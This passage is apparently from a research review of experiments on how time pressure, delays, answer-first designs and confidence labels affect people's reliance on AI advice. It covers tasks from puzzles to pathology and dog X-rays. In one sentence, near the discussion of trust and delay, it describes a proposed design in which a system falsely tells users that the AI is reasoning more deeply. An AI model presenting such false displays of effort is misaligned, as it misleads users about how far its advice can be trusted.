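When the AI's advice came first, overreliance rose by 18 percentage points under time pressure, but the score fell by only 0.03. The drop was small partly because overreliance can occur only on the 40% of puzzles where the AI did not recommend the best medicine. An 18-point rise on those puzzles means people copied bad advice on about seven more puzzles per hundred overall.

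Copying on those seven puzzles also lowered scores less than it might seem. Suppose that half of them had inferior advice and half had wrong advice. Hurried people without AI scored only 0.51, so copying an inferior recommendation, worth 0.5, would lose them almost nothing, and copying a wrong one would lose them about half a point. The extra copying would then lower the average score by about 0.02, compared with about 0.05 if people would otherwise have found the best medicine every time. People who copy more bad advice under pressure probably also copy more good advice, which earns them a full point on the other 60% of puzzles.

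In the same table, people who worked without AI and without the clock took 42 seconds longer per puzzle and scored 0.15 higher than those who worked with the clock. When the AI's advice came first, people without the clock took 35 seconds longer and scored 0.03 higher, a difference that could be due to chance. The advice had already provided most of the accuracy that extra time could add in this task. Advice-first participants earned about 0.6 points per minute without the clock and 1.1 with it, so a slower pace would make sense for them only if errors had very serious consequences.

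For another group, each puzzle came at random with no advice, with advice shown alongside the puzzle, or with advice shown only after the person had given an initial answer. Without time pressure, these people overrelied more on advice shown alongside the puzzle than people who always received it that way, perhaps because scarce advice seems more valuable. Under time pressure, this difference disappeared.

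Swaroop and colleagues could also predict from the first ten minutes of a session who would overrely more in the last ten, although personality questionnaires predicted this only weakly. The half of participants who overrelied less scored higher than both the AI and people without AI. Part of this advantage is automatic, because copying less bad advice raises the score. But most of it remained when the researchers sorted participants by their overreliance in the first half of the session and scored them on the second half.

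### Right advice and wrong advice counted separately

Overreliance covers only cases where the advice is wrong, but the bookkeeping identity also requires the effect of time when the advice is right. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured both. They gave 485 people problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which have an obvious answer that is wrong. Participants could choose to open a chatbot on all but one of the problems, and on each one it randomly gave either the correct answer or the obvious wrong one. Some participants had 30 seconds per problem and the others had no limit.

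Among people who opened the chat at least twice, accuracy without the time limit was about nine points higher on right-advice cases (80.0% versus 71.3%) and about eight points higher on wrong-advice cases (20.4% versus 12.1%). Because more time went with higher accuracy on both kinds of case, Shaw and Nave's data have no break-even point above which more time lowers overall accuracy, unlike the invented example earlier in this report.

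Shaw and Nave's design probably exaggerates the benefit. They counted a problem as wrong if the participant ran out of time, and opening a chat and reading the reply uses up some of the 30 seconds. A participant who would have answered correctly at second 31 lowers the hurried group's accuracy without having made a worse judgment. The comparison also covers only people who chose to open the chat repeatedly, and the countdown may have changed who did so.

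Time pressure did not clearly make people follow the chatbot more. They opened it on 54% of problems without the time limit and 50% with it. After opening it, they followed right advice less often under pressure (67%, versus 80% without the limit) and wrong advice about as often (72% versus 75%). Chance could explain why the drop was larger for right advice. The wrong advice matched the answer people would give on instinct, so a hurried person who opened the chat but answered on instinct, without weighing the advice, would appear to have followed wrong advice or rejected right advice.

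Wrong advice was the larger problem. Even with unlimited time, frequent users of the chatbot answered only 20.4% of problems correctly when it was wrong, while 46.9% of participants solved the one problem presented without a chatbot. In another experiment, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each problem whether they had been right. Among those who had opened the chat, this raised the rate of rejecting wrong advice from 20% to 42%. Many people seem to have been able to check the advice but saw little reason to, and a longer time limit does not give them one.

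*Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives* (Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky, 2026) is a registered trial that varies the penalty for errors but gives every group the same time per task. The researchers planned to run it from 30 September to 7 October 2026 with 400 people, who would count objects in images with and without an AI that is right two-thirds of the time. A correct answer earns 25 cents, and a wrong one costs 12.5, 25 or 37.5 cents, depending on the group. The trial can show whether larger penalties make people attempt fewer tasks and get a larger share of them right, which in an evidence accumulation model would mean a higher threshold. Because the time limit is the same for everyone, the trial cannot show the effect of a longer one. The registry entry, last updated on 15 September, contains no results.

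### Time before the advice and time after it

In an answer-first design, the total decision time includes the time to form an answer and the time to reconsider it once the advice appears. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, shortened each part separately. Participants worked on spatial reasoning problems and estimated the number of objects. They followed the AI more when they had longer to make the final decision. The effect of the time allowed for the initial answer depended on the task.

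This seems to contradict Rastogi and colleagues, whose participants followed the AI less on planted errors when they had more time. The two results are consistent if extra time helps people move away from the answer they started with, which is the AI's when they see its advice first and their own when they answer first. Cao and colleagues found that participants generally stuck to their own first answer. Someone with only a few seconds to reconsider will tend to keep that answer, while someone with longer can take the AI's suggestion seriously.

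If this explanation is right, slowing an advice-first decision should mainly reduce overreliance, and slowing the reconsideration step of an answer-first decision should mainly reduce underreliance. Extra time may help more at the reconsideration step, because underreliance caused more errors than overreliance in Berger and colleagues' datasets. But relying more on the AI raises accuracy only if the AI is right more often than the answers people give up for it.

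In Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment, however, answer-first participants followed bad advice slightly more under time pressure. The time limit shortened both the first answer and the reconsideration. Having less time to reconsider should make people keep their first answers, but a rushed first answer is also weaker and easier to abandon, so the two effects may have worked against each other. Older research on automation is also divided. According to a review in a recent study of pathologists, Rice and colleagues found in 2008 that time pressure increased people's dependence on automation, while Rieger and Manzey found in 2022 that it reduced it.

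The same question of order arises when people use chatbots on longer tasks. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to act as city councillors and decide whether to accept a company's offer to settle a water contamination case. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes to read seven documents, some of them irrelevant or untrustworthy, and write an essay defending their decision. A chatbot that could answer questions about the documents was available for the first third of that time, the final third, all of it, or none of it. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgments about how far to trust them, and lost points for fabrications, repetition and writing errors.

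| Chatbot available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Gain from extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 0.71 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.22 |
| Final third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 3.91 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 3.01 |

Twenty more minutes helped people who started on their own about three times as much as people who started with the chatbot. The interaction between time and access is very unlikely to be due to chance. There is weaker evidence that starting alone leads to better essays when people have plenty of time, because none of the differences between the 30-minute scores was statistically significant on its own.

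Zhi and colleagues also counted the arguments in each essay that did not appear in the chatbot's replies. With more time, people who started alone added about two such arguments, while people who started with the chatbot added almost none. This was true even of those who had the chatbot for only the first 10 of their 30 minutes, although they then worked alone for 20 minutes, as long as the people who received it at the end. The result looks more like a constant push than a head start that fades, although essays differ greatly from the two-option choices that those models describe.

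An essay score counts arguments and does not measure whether the decision was right. People given more time usually write more, so the gains in the table don't show that accuracy improved. Comparing the groups at 30 minutes is more informative, because everyone had the same time to write.

### Pathologists with ten seconds

Nearly all the participants so far were new to their task. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 professionals who work with pathology samples, 25 of them pathologists. Just over half of the 28 had more than 15 years of experience. The participants estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. This estimate matters because a genetic test can produce a false negative if too little of the DNA in the sample comes from the tumour.

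The participants judged 20 images alone, then judged them again two weeks later with the AI's estimate beside each image. The second round was an advice-first design, but the researchers could compare its results with each person's unaided answers from the first. Half of the images in each round came with a 10-second countdown. Ten seconds was the average time per image of the fastest person in a pilot test, according to *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis of what appears to be the same experiment. The image blurred three-quarters of the way through the countdown, but participants could still submit an estimate after the countdown ended.

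When the experts worked alone, their average error was 13.6 percentage points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the AI, it was 11.7 without the countdown and 12.2 with it. The countdown seemed to do less harm when the experts had advice, as in the alien puzzles, but the difference between the two increases could easily have been due to chance.

The experts also relied more on the AI when hurried. On a scale from 0 (keeping their earlier estimate) to 1 (adopting the AI's), their average rose from 0.48 to 0.54. Rosbach and colleagues found about the same difference between neighbouring bands of professional experience, with the less experienced relying more on the AI.

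The result could have explanations other than greater susceptibility to the AI. If the same images had the countdown in both rounds, as the design implies, the hurried experts' earlier estimates were also less accurate, so it was sensible to give them less weight. The scale also measures inconsistency as well as the AI's influence. An expert who ignored the AI but happened to give a different number two weeks later would still score above zero, and hurried estimates are likely to vary more. A group that judged the images twice without AI would have shown how much of the score comes from this variation.

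Rosbach and colleagues then counted harmful switches, in which the expert's first estimate was on the correct side of the 25% threshold for DNA sequencing, the AI's was on the wrong side, and the expert's second estimate moved to the wrong side too. Experts made 19 harmful switches in 280 estimates (about 7%) with the countdown and the same number in 280 without it. The average error in these cases was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without. The researchers conclude that time pressure makes such errors more severe. With only 19 cases in each condition and errors that varied by about 20 points, a gap this size could easily arise by chance.

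The AI reduced the average error, but helpful switches, from the wrong side of the threshold to the right side, were less common than harmful ones (29 against 38). An AI can therefore bring estimates closer to the truth on average while making the decisions that depend on them slightly worse. Whether extra time improves accuracy could also depend on which a hospital measures, the estimates or the decisions.

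The 2024 analysis adds a reason to be careful about slowing experts down: confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that agrees with what one already believes. When the AI's estimate was wrong in the same direction as the expert's earlier estimate, and close to it, the AI's estimate had more than twice the influence of the expert's own on the final answer. When the two estimates were far apart, they had about equal influence. The countdown weakened the link between how closely the AI agreed with experts and how far they followed it. Unhurried experts relied on the AI less overall, but they seem to have been more inclined to accept it when it shared their mistake. Extra time might therefore strengthen a shared error on cases that are difficult for both the expert and the AI. However, Rosbach and colleagues looked only at cases in which the final estimate was wrong, which may make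 the bias look stronger than it is.

### Haste, delay and stronger AI

The experiments mostly compare too little time with enough, whereas a hospital considering a compulsory pause would be adding time for doctors who already work at their normal pace. Swaroop and colleagues' unhurried participants chose their own pace, as did Shaw and Nave's. Rastogi and colleagues picked 10 to 25 seconds because a pilot study suggested that this covered the range from necessary to sufficient. Because accuracy flattens as time increases, going from enough time to more than enough is likely to help less than any of these comparisons suggest. Zhi and colleagues come closest to testing this, because their longer time, 30 minutes, exceeded the 20 minutes that people in their pilot study took on average with no limit. But their shorter time was 10 minutes, so their results do not separate the gain between 10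 and 20 minutes from the gain between 20 and 30.

The advice in these experiments was also poor by current standards. It was right in 58% of cases in the student task and about half the time in the chatbot task, and it scored 0.70 on the alien puzzles. The pathology model was highly accurate on only about half of the images. Researchers need errors to study how people respond to them, but frequent errors make slowing down look more valuable. If extra time raised accuracy by 19 points whenever the advice was wrong, as it did on the planted errors, overall accuracy would rise by about eight points with an AI that is right 58% of the time, but by only about one point with an AI that is right 95% of the time. With the more accurate AI, a one-point fall in accuracy on cases where the advice was right would cancel the gain.

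A stronger AI would probably also make different errors. A careful person could often detect the errors in the student and chatbot tasks, either because they contradicted the facts on the screen or because anyone could work out the answer. As AI improves, it should make fewer such errors, and the remaining ones are more likely to occur where the available evidence misleads people too, so that extra time does not help.

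The tasks were short, and most gave people nothing further to look up. A participant predicting a student's result had the same ten facts after 25 seconds as after 10, whereas a doctor can use extra time to get new information. Only the essay task gave people much more to learn with extra time, because its seven documents were too long to read comfortably in the 10-minute limit. The longer limit most helped people who had to start on the documents without the chatbot.

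## Experiments that slow people down by changing how advice is given

The timed experiments controlled how long people had, but mostly didn't control how they used that time. Other experiments change how the advice is given. A system can withhold its advice until the person has answered, make them wait for it, or show it only when they ask. Explanations and questions also add time. If time itself improved decisions, the procedures that add the most time should help the most. If the benefit comes from what people do with the time, a procedure could help without adding any, and a long delay might not help at all.

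### Three ways to interrupt a quick decision

Cognitive forcing means interrupting a quick judgment at the moment of decision so that the person thinks it through. In hospitals, a checklist or a diagnostic time-out can do this. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied it to AI advice. Online workers saw photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. They chose both ingredients from lists of about ten options. A simulated AI gave good advice on 75% of the meals. On the rest, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else.

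Some participants had no AI. Others saw its advice immediately, with an explanation of how much carbohydrate each replacement would save and how similar it would taste. In a variant of this design, participants also saw the AI's confidence when it was low. The remaining three designs used cognitive forcing. In one, participants answered first and could then revise. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the advice and saw a message that the AI was processing the image. In the third, they saw the advice only if they clicked a button.

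The analysis covers 199 people. Each completed two blocks of 12 scored meals, with a different design in each block. The table combines the two designs with immediate advice into one group and the three with forcing into another.

| Share of correct choices | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredient to remove, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Ingredient to remove, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
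| Both choices, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Both choices, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing reduced the share of people who removed the ingredient the AI suggested from 64% to 48%. But people with no AI did much better on the same meals, so forcing undid only part of the harm from wrong advice. Across all meals, forcing made no detectable difference to accuracy.

Buçinca and colleagues also found no significant differences among the three forcing designs. One design held the advice back for half a minute and another only until the person clicked, so this result is weak evidence against the idea that time itself helps. Each participant saw only two of nine designs, including three exploratory ones that the paper leaves out, so the experiment could have missed sizeable differences. The researchers also did not report how long people took per meal.

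All three designs let people study the meal before seeing the advice. Buçinca and colleagues expected people to form their own answer during the 30-second wait and then check the AI's explanation against it. In Rastogi and colleagues' experiment, people could already see the AI's prediction during the extra time.

People who ask for advice do not always check it. Shaw and Nave's participants also chose when to open the chatbot, and they usually followed its wrong answers.

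### Who benefited, and who liked it

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate advice (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but not as more difficult. With forcing, they trusted the AI slightly less and wanted to use the system slightly less, but chance could explain both differences. Buçinca and colleagues nevertheless describe a tradeoff between how well a design works and how much people like it. Their main evidence is that people who trusted and liked the system more did worse when its advice was wrong. This correlation could reflect differences between people as well as between designs.

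Buçinca and colleagues also split participants by Need for Cognition, a personality measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of people who removed the right ingredient by similar amounts in both halves, from 8% to 29% among high scorers and from 9% to 26% among low scorers. The share who got both choices right rose more among high scorers (from 2% to 11%) than among low scorers (from 3% to 6%). Of these last two gains, only the high scorers' was statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that forcing mainly helps people who already like to think. But they tested each half separately, and finding a significant gain in only one half does not show that the halves differ.

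The high scorers also disliked forcing. Their trust in the AI fell from 3.89 to 3.56 and their wish to use the system fell from 3.75 to 3.44, while the low scorers' ratings did not change significantly.

### Answering first without taking longer

Answering before seeing the AI's advice adds a step, and in *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) expected it to slow professionals down substantially. They asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven of the radiologists saw the AI's assessment together with the X-ray, and eight saw it only after recording their own. The researchers deliberately included many X-rays on which experts disagreed, so the cases were difficult for people.

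Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, but the study was too small to establish that the times were equal. Individual radiologists' averages ranged from just over a minute to more than six, so the study could have missed a one-minute difference between the groups. In Swaroop and colleagues' alien puzzles, too, answering first added only about three seconds when there was no time limit.

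The order of the steps still affected the radiologists' decisions. When the AI flagged a finding, the advice-first group reported it 71% of the time and the answer-first group 65%. The gap came mainly from findings that were not urgent. For findings that needed immediate care, the rates were 67% and 65%, perhaps because the radiologists examined these more carefully regardless of the AI's advice.

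Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice changed only 70 of their 10,560 assessments. When they disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer about 95% of the time, and they often spent little time looking at its advice. In terms of the drift-diffusion model, they had already reached their threshold when the advice arrived. Answering first seems to protect people from wrong advice partly by making them less receptive to any advice.

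The answer-first group also rated the AI useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% in the advice-first group. They gave it much lower marks for speeding up their work, even though both groups took about the same time. A second step may be unpopular because it feels like an interruption, whether or not it takes extra time.

Seeing the advice first may also have helped radiologists notice when they needed information that a longer look at the same X-ray would not have given them. When they identified an urgent finding that the AI had not flagged, the advice-first group wanted a colleague's opinion 22% of the time, compared with 9% for the answer-first group. These figures are uncertain because some radiologists never asked for a second opinion.

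### Slower algorithms and the trust they earn

A delay can help people judge how good an AI is. In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy*, Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) varied the speed of an algorithm that advised people on simple visual recognition tasks. People followed good algorithms more, and bad ones somewhat less, when the algorithms were slower. In *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction*, a thesis on the same experiments, Park (2020) adds that people often used the wait to think about how they and the algorithm had each reached an estimate, and to compare the two.

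This is more useful than a general reluctance to take advice, because it should reduce underreliance on good algorithms and overreliance on bad ones. But the result concerns an algorithm's overall quality. Judging that better does not guarantee better decisions when the advice is wrong, because someone who correctly decides that an algorithm is good may also follow it on the few occasions when it is mistaken.

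People may also treat the delay as evidence about the advice. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven experiments on this with 1,928 people. In the first few, participants imagined working in university admissions or sales and received predictions from an algorithm or a colleague. The researchers described each prediction as arriving, for example, "immediately" or "after a long pause", without making anyone wait.

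Participants judged slow predictions from a colleague as more accurate than fast ones, but slow predictions from an algorithm as less accurate. In one experiment, the average rating on a seven-point scale was 3.34 for a colleague's fast predictions and 4.85 for slow ones, compared with 4.91 and 4.69 for an algorithm's. People took slowness as a sign of effort in both cases. But 81% thought making predictions was difficult for a person, while 79% thought it was easy for an algorithm, and the algorithm's apparent effort did not improve their opinion of its predictions.

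Efendić and colleagues showed 236 people an algorithm's predictions for 12 football matches, describing all of them as fast to some people and all of them as slow to others. People rated the slow predictions lower in quality, and the gap grew from 0.44 points for the first match to 0.78 for the last. In a later experiment with money at stake, people were also less willing to rely on slow algorithmic predictions.

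Maehigashi and Yamada (2023), in *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction*, made people wait between 1 and 20 seconds for a partner to act. Longer waits reduced both trust in the partner and reliance on it. This happened both online and with a robot in the same room.

With chatbots, the effect can be the opposite. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, gave 240 people writing or advice tasks and a chatbot that took 2, 9 or 20 seconds to begin each answer. The same model wrote the answers in every group, and the text appeared at the same speed once it started. People who waited only 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful and useful than people who waited longer did. Many who waited longer thought the chatbot was deliberating, though the longest waits sometimes frustrated people.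 The delay did not change how people used the chatbot, such as how often they wrote prompts. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), participants also interpreted a chatbot's displayed thinking time as effort, and users of a chatbot designed to offer expertise described more trust and acceptance.

The difference may depend on how difficult people think the task is for the machine. Efendić and colleagues tested this by telling participants that some predictions were easy, because nine or ten pieces of information were available, and others very difficult, because only one or two were. Participants judged slower predictions to be more accurate when the prediction was difficult, averaged over human and algorithmic predictions. People may see drafting text or advising a friend on a career change as difficult for a chatbot, and so find a pause appropriate. If so, a delay could raise trust most on difficult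 cases, where the advice is more likely to be wrong.

### Why extra trust can make overreliance worse

The way an answer appears on screen can change people's opinion of the same text. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. The site sometimes displayed a stored answer all at once instead of generating a new one that appeared gradually. Among votes that picked a winner, the same text won 57% of the time when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared all at once. Voters also called the text incorrect more often when it appeared all at once.

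When heavy traffic made visitors wait longer for answers, those answers gained no detectable advantage in the votes, and each doubling of the wait reduced the share of visitors who asked a follow-up question by 1.3 percentage points. Tan and colleagues' result may not extend to every kind of delay. But the votes show that people can mistake features of an answer's delivery for features of its content.

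Suppose that a delay makes an AI seem more careful, so that people follow its advice 10 percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong. On a yes-or-no task with an AI that is right 90% of the time, people would gain nine correct answers per hundred cases and lose one. Accuracy would rise by eight points, but overreliance would also rise, by 10 points on the cases where the AI is wrong. A delay meant to help people catch the AI's errors would therefore make them catch fewer. On difficult cases where the AI is right only 40% of the time, people would gain four correct answers and lose six, so accuracy would fall by two points.

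*Faster AI Isn't Always Perceived as Better*, Neuroscience News' summary of a New York University study by Tan and colleagues, warns that people may trust slower systems too much, whether or not their answers are better. Designers could also use this effect deliberately. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes a forced pause when a user trusts the AI too much, and a message that the AI is reasoning more deeply when the user trusts it too little, even though it does no extra reasoning. Both interventions add a delay, but one aims to reduce reliance and the other to increase it, so what people believe about a delay may matter as much as its length.

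### A fast assistant and a slow one

Late advice gives people time to form their own impression first. Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, studied this with 17 people in a virtual-reality drone task. As the drone flew over a dark landscape, participants decided whether objects on the ground were targets. A marker over each object turned red or blue to show the AI's answer. A fast assistant answered immediately and was right 78% of the time, while a slow one took roughly 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was right 90% of the time.

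When the advice was wrong, participants were correct 50.2% of the time with the fast assistant and 61.1% with the slow one. When the advice was right, the figures were 87.1% and 90.3%. Baker and colleagues conclude that instant advice causes "blind compliance", while delayed advice conflicts with an impression people have already formed.

The experiment cannot establish that the delay caused the better result on wrong-advice cases, because the slow assistant was also more reliable. The delay is still a plausible cause, since greater reliability would normally make people follow an assistant more, including when it is wrong. But participants had only about 2.5 seconds to respond, so some may have answered before the slow assistant gave its advice, in which case wrong advice could not have misled them. The paper also describes its six blocks inconsistently, in one place as comparing the two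 assistants and in another as comparing low and high workload.

Baker and colleagues simulated teams of eight by combining answers that participants had given individually. They report that these teams reached 100% accuracy when the slow assistant was wrong and 74% when the fast assistant was wrong.

### Explanations and questions

People can also spend extra time absorbing an argument for the AI's answer. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether students would pass a class or whether adults earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a language model's prediction, and some also read an explanation in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The model was right in roughly 70% of cases.

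The explanations did not significantly change accuracy. People relied on the model more when they saw explanations than when they saw the prediction alone, but the difference was statistically significant only for the neutral explanations. Reliance tapered off with the explanations meant to be most persuasive, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. An exploratory analysis suggested that much of the increase came from cases where the model was wrong, which would explain why following a fairly good model more often did not make people more accurate.

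People took longest to decide after the extremely persuasive explanations, although times varied greatly. Marusich and colleagues started the timer only once the whole explanation had appeared, so these times exclude the time people spent watching the text appear word by word. The styles were similar in length, so the amount of text is unlikely to explain the delay. People seem to have spent longer weighing the argument without getting better at recognising wrong predictions.

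Being asked questions can make people less careful if it leads them to think the AI has understood them. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked 180 people to use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. Each person then received one good response and two that each broke a stated requirement, such as a budget limit.

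The questions made the conversation longer, but people who had answered them spent less time reviewing the responses. They felt better understood and accepted more responses unchanged, including ones with errors. They were especially likely to accept an error in a part of the decision that the questions had covered.

Questions that challenge people to examine the advice might work better. *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) tested such questions as one of six kinds of support for diabetes meal planning. The questions did not significantly improve accuracy, but only 18 people received them, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Zheng and colleagues cite other research in which questions prompting people to reason about an AI's answer helped them recognise flawed claims.

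### The cost in time and good advice

Buçinca and colleagues' forcing designs provide the strongest evidence that people can do better when the AI's advice is wrong. In those cases, forcing raised accuracy in choosing the ingredient to remove from 8% to 27%, but overall accuracy rose only from 56% to 57%. Because overall accuracy is a weighted average of cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong, accuracy when the AI was right must have fallen from about 72% to 67%.

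Fogliato and colleagues report accuracy separately for cases where the AI was wrong and cases where it was right. They do so for the findings on which they expected experts to agree most, where the correct answer is most certain. When the AI was wrong, radiologists who answered before seeing the advice were right 66% of the time, compared with 62% for those who saw the advice first. When the AI was right, the figures were 94% and 96%.

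| Procedure, compared with immediate advice | Change when AI is wrong | Change when AI is right | Break-even accuracy of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forcing, ingredient to remove | +19 points | about −5 points | about 80% |
| Forcing, both choices | +6 points | about −5 points | about 55% |
| Answer first, dog X-rays | +4 points | −2 points | about 67% |

The procedure lowers people's overall accuracy when the AI's accuracy is above the break-even value. The meal AI was right 75% of the time, so forcing slightly helped people choose the ingredient to remove but slightly reduced the share who got both choices right. The veterinary AI was right 94% of the time across all findings, well above the break-even value for answering first. All of these estimates are rough, because rounding in the published figures could shift the calculated losses for the meals by more than a point, and chance could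 explain the differences between the two groups of radiologists.

The procedures also differ in how much time they take. Over 100 meals, forcing would produce about five more correct ingredients when the AI is wrong and about four fewer when it is right. If the 30-second wait works as well as the average forcing design, it could add up to 50 minutes to those 100 meals for a net gain of about one correct ingredient. Answering first added no detectable time for the radiologists, but it led them to reject some good advice. Buçinca and colleagues did not report how long people took, so the time added by giving advice on request is unknown.

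When the advice is wrong, people seem to benefit more from examining the case before the advice influences them than from the extra time itself. The radiologist study comes closest to testing this directly, because its two groups spent about the same time per image but followed the AI's flags at different rates. A stronger test would fix the total time per case and vary only when the advice appears.

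Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the most effective forcing procedures only for the small fraction of cases where they are likely to improve the decision substantially. People would then avoid the extra effort on most cases and reject less good advice, but the system would have to choose when to use the procedures before anyone knows whether its advice is wrong.

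## Experiments that give difficult cases more time

A radiologist's hours are limited, so when a system slows people down on only some cases, the added seconds usually come from other cases. Suppose a team has 1,750 seconds for 100 cases. It can spend 17.5 seconds on each, or 10 seconds on each of 80 easy cases and 47.5 seconds on each of 20 difficult ones. Both plans take the same total time, so any difference in accuracy comes from how the team divides it.

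AI confidence is an easy way to choose which cases should get extra time, but the extra time helps only if the person can do better than the AI.

### When it pays to move time between cases

Moving time to difficult cases can backfire even without an AI. In one version of the drift-diffusion model, people gather evidence until time is up. If 80 cases are easy for them (drift 2) and 20 are difficult (drift 0.5), the result depends on how much evidence they can gather in 17.5 seconds.

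| 17.5 seconds equals | Division of time | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, difficult | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit of time | Equal | 97.7% | 69.1% | 92.0% |
| 1 unit of time | 10 s or 47.5 s | 93.5% | 79.5% | 90.7% |
| 4 units of time | Equal | almost 100% | 84.1% | 96.8% |
| 4 units of time | 10 s or 47.5 s | 99.9% | 95.0% | 98.9% |

When time is short, people need their full 17.5 seconds even on easy cases, which outnumber difficult ones four to one. If they have plenty of time, they don't need all of it for the easy cases.

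AI advice changes the calculation, because someone with only 10 seconds can copy it. Rastogi and colleagues base their rule for dividing time on this. They start from the bookkeeping identity and let both of the person's accuracy rates depend on the time t:

accuracy(t) = q · r(t) + (1 − q) · w(t)

Here w(t) is one minus the rate at which people follow wrong advice. (A later version of the equation in their paper omits the "one minus", which would count following wrong advice as a success.) They reason that a person with no time can only copy the AI, and that people rely more on their own judgment as they get more time. If the AI is more accurate than the person when it is confident and less accurate when it is unsure, extra time should lower accuracy on high-confidence cases and raise it on low-confidence ones.

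Under that assumption, the best plan is to give high-confidence cases the minimum time and divide the rest equally among the other cases. With 80 high-confidence cases and a minimum of 10 seconds, the other 20 get 47.5 seconds each. Rastogi and colleagues advise keeping the minimum above zero so that a person still looks at every case, since the AI's confidence may be misplaced.

The assumption that extra time does harm on high-confidence cases is stronger than needed to justify giving them less time. Moving time from one case to another is worthwhile whenever the time helps more on the second case. In the researchers' first experiment, extra time made no visible difference to how often people disagreed with the AI's unaltered predictions. That would be enough to justify taking time from some of those cases, provided that people could use it on others.

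### Testing the rule

Rastogi and colleagues tested the rule with 479 online workers, again asking them to predict whether students would pass a class. To give people something to contribute, they trained the AI on only seven of the ten facts that participants could see. The three missing facts, which included weekly study time, ranked second to fourth in importance. Participants judged 40 test cases. The AI's confidence was at least 75% on half of these cases, and it was right on 70% of that half. Its overall accuracy was 60%, which implies that it was right on only half of the low-confidence cases.

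The researchers randomly assigned people to five groups. One had no AI, and the other four saw the AI's predictions. Two of those four followed the rule, and one of these two was also shown the AI's confidence, "low" or "high", as the reason for the time they were given.

| Group | Seconds, low confidence | Seconds, high confidence | Overall accuracy | Accuracy, low confidence and AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
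| No AI | 25 | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| Equal time | 17.5 | 17.5 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| Random time | 10 or 25 | 10 or 25 | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| Rule | 25 | 10 | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| Rule with reason | 25 | 10 | 61.9% | 43.8% |

The rule did not improve overall accuracy. None of the groups with AI did better than the people without it, although the people without AI had more time on average.

The extra seconds helped little even on the low-confidence cases, where the rule gave people more time. When the AI was wrong on these cases, people with 25 seconds were right only about one percentage point more often than people with 17.5 seconds. People without AI also had 25 seconds for these cases, and they were right 61.8% of the time. The AI's wrong advice made the others less accurate, and more time alone did not prevent this.

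Giving people a reason, the AI's confidence level, helped more. The group that saw it was right on 43.8% of these cases, and that group's lead over the other groups with AI is unlikely to be due to chance. But showing the confidence level recovered only about a quarter of the accuracy that people lost by seeing wrong advice. No group saw the confidence level without the changed times, so it alone might have worked just as well.

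These cases also made up only a quarter of the test, so a gain of seven points on them adds less than two points to overall accuracy. The group that saw the reason finished 0.4 points ahead of the equal-time group overall. That group seems to have lost about 1.5 points on the remaining cases, though a difference that small could be chance.

Other research gives less reason to rely on a confidence label. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), when the AI was wrong, raters who saw its judgment and confidence had about 30% lower odds of being right than unaided raters. Raters who saw only the judgment did not do significantly worse than unaided raters, but this does not show that adding the confidence caused the lower odds.

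Advice can still be useful when the AI has low confidence. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* examined 122 items on which the AI had low confidence. The AI got 46 of them right, and on those items one form of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points. On the 76 it got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. If extra time on low-confidence cases makes people discount the AI, they may lose some of the gain on items it gets right.

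### Distrust on the quick cases

Rastogi and colleagues expected people with only 10 seconds to usually accept the AI's prediction. But people who followed the rule without knowing the reason for it agreed with the AI on 84% of high-confidence cases, compared with about 88% in the equal-time and random-time groups.

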